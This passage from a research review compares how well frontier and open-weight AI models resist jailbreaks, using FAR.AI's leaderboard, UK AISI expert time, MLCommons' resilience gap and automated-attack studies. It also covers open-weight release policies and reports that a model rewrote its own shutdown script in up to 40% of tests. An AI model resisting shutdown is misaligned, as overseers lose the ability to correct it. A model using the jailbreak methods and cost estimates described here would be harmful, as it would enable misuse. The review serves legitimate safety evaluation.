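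Even a jailbreak that works every time gives an attacker almost no uplift if a textbook or another model could have provided the same help. Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, which rules out lost ability, a common reason for useless answers. But they didn't measure whether anyone could carry out an attack by following the model's advice, and a detailed answer about a weapon can still be wrong at a step that matters.

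### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI (2026) evaluated V4-Pro in April and put its general abilities about eight months behind the best US models. The evaluation covered ability and cost but included no jailbreak tests. CAISI tested safeguards more fully in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released that model in June, and CAISI ran it on CAISI's own servers with no added filters, as a person hosting the model might.

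GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. So refusals don't fall as sharply in every open-weight model as they did in V4-Pro, at least against public jailbreaks.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten of the exploit-writing tasks in ExploitBench, and it refused none of them. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%, but the result still contrasts clearly with the first test. GLM-5.2 apparently declined requests that sounded malicious and helped with the rest. Anthropic's classifiers, which a downloaded model lacks, flagged nearly all of Fable 5's runs on the same benchmark.

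The non-profit SaferAI got a similar result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the US models. CAISI graded how fully the models answered, not whether the answers were correct.

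All these figures understate what a determined user could get from the model. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it attacked the model only through prompts and did not remove its trained refusals.

The next models were better at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests a threat to small, poorly protected companies but is little evidence of how it would do against well-defended ones.

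Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights two weeks later. In September CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. The comparison reflects the choice an attacker faces, but it can't show whose refusal training is better, because the protected Claude models have classifiers that a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 doesn't.

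### What DeepSeek has published on safety

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to assess the version of V4-Pro that it released in August. According to the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee didn't depend on them. This makes the assessment more independent than a company's test of its own product, though DeepSeek still chose the assessor.

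Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa para saber si su V4 Pro escapa* (2026) reports that Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one. FAR.AI's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to the August version without a new test. However, Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the safeguards were still fragile when someone tried to bypass them, especially in cybersecurity.

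Concordia tested whether the model would accept being shut down. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. This is an alignment failure rather than a jailbreak, but it shows that a business hosting the model without filters may get noticeably worse behaviour than DeepSeek's own customers do.

On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

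| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

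DeepSeek acknowledges in the policy that its server-side filters aren't included with the weights, so it will test every model without them before an open release. This covers a user who downloads the model and changes nothing. It doesn't cover someone who retrains the model, because removing the filters leaves the model's own refusals in place. To cover that case, DeepSeek would also have to test a version with the refusals removed, as Anthropic does with its helpful-only models.

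The threshold between L1 and L2 also rises with each new release, because L1 covers models weaker than one already available, on the reasoning that they add little danger. If DeepSeek had judged cyber ability by ExploitBench alone, a model scoring 28% would have been L2 before Kimi K3's weights came out and L1 afterwards, although it was no less dangerous. A careless release by one company would therefore loosen the rules at another.

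According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek also promises to keep its safety evaluators independent of the staff who manage releases. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders will have trouble checking an L3 decision.

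The policy requires future model cards to state which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it released the model. That would be a change for the Chinese AI industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

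### Safeguards built into the weights

One way to build a safeguard into the weights is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, with no loss of general performance. Without such an attack, filtering worked about as well as the best safeguards that developers add after the main training, and under attack it held up better.

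The limit of 300 million tokens sounds large but isn't expensive. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 7 billion parameters, that gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about nine hours. The result means an attacker must do more than a casual fine-tune and also find dangerous material to train on, which may be harder. It doesn't show that a well-funded group would fail.

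Filtering training data should work better against biological weapons than against hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant, but a model that can repair software needs to know how software breaks. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using documents the user supplies, and an agent with a search tool could look up some of what its developer left out.

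The other approach is to train refusals that resist later alteration. Deliberate retraining could still remove the deeper refusals that Qi and colleagues trained. The 2026 results for *Fail-Closed Alignment* concern jailbreaks, and resisting a prompt is easier than resisting someone who can change every parameter. *Deep Ignorance* found that data filtering and circuit-breaking, a training method that interrupts harmful answers, complemented each other. But circuit-breaking on its own failed completely in the 2025 retest of published defences, so most of the protection against retraining probably has to come from keeping harmful knowledge out of the training data.

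Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a Concordia researcher, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons. Z.ai said it had added request screening, monitoring and refusal training, but only the refusal training is part of the weights.

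### The case for and against open release

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, support economic growth and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Good evidence supports the last claim. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and nearly all the detailed research on why refusals fail used open-weight models.

Businesses also get a cheaper model that they can adapt, run without sending data to anyone, and rely on keeping. Fable 5's users lost access within hours of a US government order, which could not have happened with a downloaded model.

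The argument that open-weight models help defenders is strongest in cybersecurity. Security researchers complained that Fable 5's classifiers blocked their ordinary work, and an open-weight model lets them do that work without asking for permission. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3, but object that attackers get the same abilities and that the safeguards are too weak to slow them down.

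Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be overstated, since Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. That was fair evidence about K3, but it was soon out of date. By late September, Anthropic had concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own.

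UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. If that holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders about half a year before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's partners used such a period to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview. The head start helps only to the extent that defenders fix the flaws they find, because attackers with open models can then look for the remaining ones.

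A developer can fairly argue that withholding a model achieves little when an equally capable one is already available. The argument fails for the first model to reach a new level of ability, and every developer who makes the argument depends on the others' restraint. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) similarly describes frontier AI as only as safe as its weakest model.

Governments could set a common limit, but China has not yet decided where to set one. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "controllability", and that Chinese laboratories have kept releasing their models' weights in the meantime.

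## Independent comparisons of jailbreak resistance

Each developer tests its models with its own requests and graders, so readers can't use the scores to rank models from different companies. Outsiders have tried to fix this by running the same test on several models. These tests measure resistance in different units, including dollars, hours of expert work and percentages, and their rankings don't always match.

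### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to estimate how much an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak for each model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

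The team collected 67 techniques, such as personas, false claims of authority and encodings, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more by hand. The team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72.

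| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

The strongest models therefore cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 and at least 50 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

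The $58 is a simple average: the team's spending on random attacks against Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and ten variations on a single idea aren't really ten weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, screens each on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. The expected cost is

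cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × r

Here c is the price of one query, s is the share of candidates that pass the screening, N is the number of candidates, W is the expected number that pass both stages, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose a query costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screening, one in 40 passes both stages, and r is 2. Each candidate takes 17.5 queries on average, and the attacker spends about $28. Without the screening, the attacker would spend about $165.

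By this measure, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where the team found any, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. The models rank in the same order as they do by the simple average, but the order of the domains changes. Cybersecurity is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by this measure. This may be because many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just passed the threshold, both of which this measure discounts.

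The $14,000 figure is a poor measure of how strong a defence is. When no attack succeeds, the formula still needs a value for W, so the researchers use 3, the same statistical limit that applied to Gray Swan's 2,000 failed submissions against Fable 5. If they had tested twice as many attacks and none had succeeded, the bound would have doubled. The figure is also the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Fable 5, because the team found no universal jailbreak in either case.

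That biology result conflicts with FAR.AI's publicity. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the organisation wrote that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the technical results, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal in biology.

No jailbreak passed the biology test against Grok 4.5, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the automated grader may account for part of the result. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the grader had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third of them. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, short of the 75% needed to pass. The misses can't be spread quite that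 evenly, because ten jailbreaks passed the biology test against the older Grok 4.3.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because running them on every request would have cost too much. The leaderboard therefore shows what one kind of search costs someone who already has FAR.AI's software, and an attacker with a better method could pay much less.

### Hours of expert work

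UK AISI measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks there, called this "a pretty rough metric" in a December 2025 talk. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, a rise that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes as roughly 40-fold.

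The comparison covers only two models. The team broke the first in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the seven hours it took to break the second included finding a new attack. The second model was harder to break, but part of the extra time came from the known attack no longer working, and any developer could have blocked that attack by training on public attacks.

Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to get the same model to help with other kinds of harm. This explains why a system card can report strong safeguards while users post screenshots of the model being offensive. Among the latest models from different companies, jailbreak times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

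He argued that such differences come mostly from companies' investment in safeguards, and only slightly from models becoming more capable. In a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, were only a little harder to attack. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, according to FAR.AI's summary of the talk). However, one science test is a crude measure of capability, and a weak correlation doesn't show what caused the rest of the variation. The gap within one model is better evidence, because the model's general capability is the same in both cases. Extra classifiers and training for biology could explain why biology took 30 times as long.

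The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that the expert time needed to find them was rising for certain models and categories. The institute's 2026 times don't continue that steep rise. Finding a universal jailbreak took six hours for GPT-5.5 in April, and often only hours in each round of testing GPT-5.6 before its launch in July.

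Those times don't prove that progress has stopped, because the attackers improve too. Davies said that each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. If a team's methods become twice as fast while the safeguards become twice as hard to break, the time stays the same. The institute also had information about GPT-5.6's safeguards that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. To separate these effects, it would have to attack old and new models with the same tools and access.

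### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an association that develops industry benchmarks, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack than in normal use. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. They put a set of hazardous prompts to a model, add publicly known jailbreaks to those prompts, and grade both sets of answers with the same automated evaluator. The result is

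resilience gap = safe-answer rate normally − safe-answer rate under attack

If a model answers 950 of 1,000 prompts safely in normal use and 750 under attack, its resilience gap is 95% − 75% = 20 percentage points. A second model that falls from 70% to 60% has a gap of 10 points, although it is less safe in both conditions. The gap measures how much protection a jailbreak removes, so ranking models by safety also requires both safe-response rates.

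The method's main strength is that Goel and colleagues change only the attack, so differences in the prompts or evaluator can't cause the fall. But the prompts come from a practice set that MLCommons gives developers. A company that trained on them could raise its model's normal rate more than its rate under attack, which would widen the gap between the two even though the model had become no easier to jailbreak.

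MLCommons treated version 0.5 as a draft. To check the method before ranking models, MLCommons tested only open-weight models and published the results without naming them. Businesses therefore can't use the results to choose a model, and the results don't cover Claude, GPT or the other closed models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The text benchmark also uses single prompts in English, so it misses attacks that build up over a conversation.

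### Thirty attacks on five models

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai, named the models they tested in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*. They applied 30 published jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests. The benchmark column below comes from a separate set of five standard safety tests, to which the researchers added no attacks.

| Model | Safe on standard benchmarks | Safe answers under attack | Requests on which all 30 attacks failed |
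|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 0% |

Grok 4.1 Fast did worst on the standard benchmarks but second best under attack. The paper's summary places it "last or near-last across all dimensions", which doesn't match the paper's table. Grok's score was 20 points lower under attack than on the standard benchmarks, the smallest drop of the five models, compared with 37 for GPT-5.2. The two scores come from different requests, so the drop isn't a true resilience gap, but it illustrates the same problem, because Grok's lower starting score left it less room to fall.

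Its average also does not show a large difference between languages. Under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese.

The last column looks alarming because it counts a request as a failure if any one of the 30 attacks succeeds. This is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could achieve on one request, but not of whether any single method is universal. If each attack worked on a different three requests, the 30 together would succeed on 90 of the 100, even though each worked on only 3%.

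### Three Claude models under automated attack

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Franco used two jailbreak methods on all three models. In a tree search, an attacking model writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and develops the others in response to the target's answers. In a persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, with no feedback.

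| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The newest of the three models was therefore the easiest to break overall. But Fable 5 often returned nothing, and an empty answer can't be harmful. Among tree-search attempts that did get an answer, the success rates were much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from declining to engage. That advantage still counts when judging the protected product, but the rates among answered attempts are more useful for judging what happens once the model replies.

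The adjustment hardly changes the results for persuasion, which remain at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Franco therefore regards persuasion as the real difference between the models. However, he attacked Fable 5.1 several months after the others, using a newer attacking model. He argues that a stronger attacker should have improved both methods about equally, but the rise was much larger for persuasion. This argument is uncertain because a persuasion attack depends entirely on one well-written prompt, so an attacker that writes better might improve persuasion more than the other method. He hasn't rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker, and he treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size.

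Anthropic's own tests support that direction, since Fable 5.1 also gave more harmful answers than Fable 5 on the API without any jailbreak.

The weak spots also differed between models. Opus 4.8 failed on 9.2% of cybersecurity attempts, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1, both of which have stricter cyber classifiers. Fable 5.1 failed on 13.5% of attempts involving criminal and economic harm, and on 45.6% of those in the psychological manipulation subcategory. This fits Davies's claim that models resist best where developers have built dedicated safeguards.

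### How judges decide what counts

All these studies rely on AI models to judge most or all of the answers, and the judges disagree about what is harmful. Franco's attack program flagged apparent successes, then five models from different companies reviewed them. An attack counted only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. In one campaign against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged answers, so counting every flagged answer would have given more than six times as many jailbreaks.

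The five judges differed greatly in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Since Gemini usually voted no, most answers needed the votes of all four other judges to count. Franco kept every vote, so he could recalculate the results for any threshold:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
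| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold, but the order of the other two depends on how many votes are required. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, and much better if all five judges must agree. Requiring five votes instead of four removes about three quarters of the successes against Opus 4.8 but only half of those against Fable 5.1. This suggests Fable 5.1's harmful answers were more clear-cut, at least to Gemini, whose vote largely determines whether the verdict is unanimous.

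In an earlier version of Franco's study, one member of a three-judge panel confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged answers, so its vote added almost no information. A panel that reviews only flagged answers also can't find successful jailbreaks that the first judge missed.

Answers that mix refusal with help are especially hard to grade. Franco read a small sample of unanimous cases and found that about a fifth began by refusing or by presenting the material as educational, then supplied what the attacker wanted. Ma and colleagues' main judge, a moderation model called Qwen3Guard, classed 80.8% of GPT-5.2's answers under attack as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so at least 26% must have counted as both a refusal and unsafe. Some of these may have been harmful answers like those Franco found, and others may have been mistakes by the judge.

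To count the requests on which all 30 attacks failed, Ma and colleagues instead used the judge that came with each attack. Some of those judges only look for stock refusal phrases, a kind of grading that Souly and colleagues had criticised for counting useless answers as successful attacks. GPT-5.2's score of 6% may therefore be too low.

Judges also differ in the kind of errors they tend to make. MLCommons adjusts its evaluator to avoid labelling a harmful answer safe, which makes false alarms more likely. FAR.AI's grader seldom raises a false alarm but misses many real jailbreaks. The same answers would probably look less safe under MLCommons' grading than under FAR.AI's.

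### Where the rankings agree and conflict

| Comparison | Unit | Attacker | What counts as a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Dollars | Fixed combinations of known techniques | One attack works on over three quarters of a domain |
| UK AISI | Expert hours | Specialists who adapt to the defence | One method works across a range of harmful requests |
| MLCommons | Percentage points | Publicly known jailbreaks | No pass mark; the score is the fall in safe answers |
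| Franco | Share of attempts | Programs, some of them adaptive | Four of five judges call the answer harmful |
| Ma and colleagues | Share of answers or requests | 30 published methods, some adaptive | An unsafe answer, or any success among 30 attacks |

OpenAI's models resisted jailbreaks better than Google's and xAI's in both comparisons that included all three companies. The order of Google and xAI is less clear. FAR.AI found Grok easier to break than Gemini, while Ma and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different versions of both models, and FAR.AI asked only about weapons and cyberattacks, whereas Ma and colleagues drew on general collections of harmful requests. Grok and Gemini also differed by only two requests out of 100 on Ma and colleagues' strictest score.

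Newer models weren't reliably more resistant to jailbreaks. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's tests. Grok 4.5 closed the gap in biology that FAR.AI had found in Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains. Both findings support Davies's view that robustness depends on specific work by the developer.

Franco and the Fudan group also agree that adaptive attacks are more dangerous than fixed ones. Fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of Franco's attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. FAR.AI's fixed attacks succeeded far more often against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because they combined several techniques and partly because those models had weaker defences.

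Opus 4.8's resistance to jailbreaks looks strong or weak depending on what counts as a successful attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, but Franco's attacks succeeded on 21.9% of attempts to get help with developing exploits. These results are compatible because 21.9% is far below the three quarters required for a jailbreak to count as universal. Anthropic should worry more about an attacker with one question than FAR.AI's result suggests. Someone who needs help with every step of a long project would find Opus 4.8 harder to misuse than Franco's rate implies.

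The results conflict most sharply for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal against it, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. UK AISI's specialists had inside information and could change their attacks when one was blocked. If their time cost $200 an hour, FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 would pay for 70 hours, and they often needed far less. The price for a skilled outsider is unknown, but it could be well below $14,000, because that bound applies only to searches through FAR.AI's collection of attacks.

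Most of the models in these studies now have successors, some of which are included in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, and they cover 54 models. For chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so OpenAI is again ahead of Google. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be about 13% against Astra and 44% against Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the grading.
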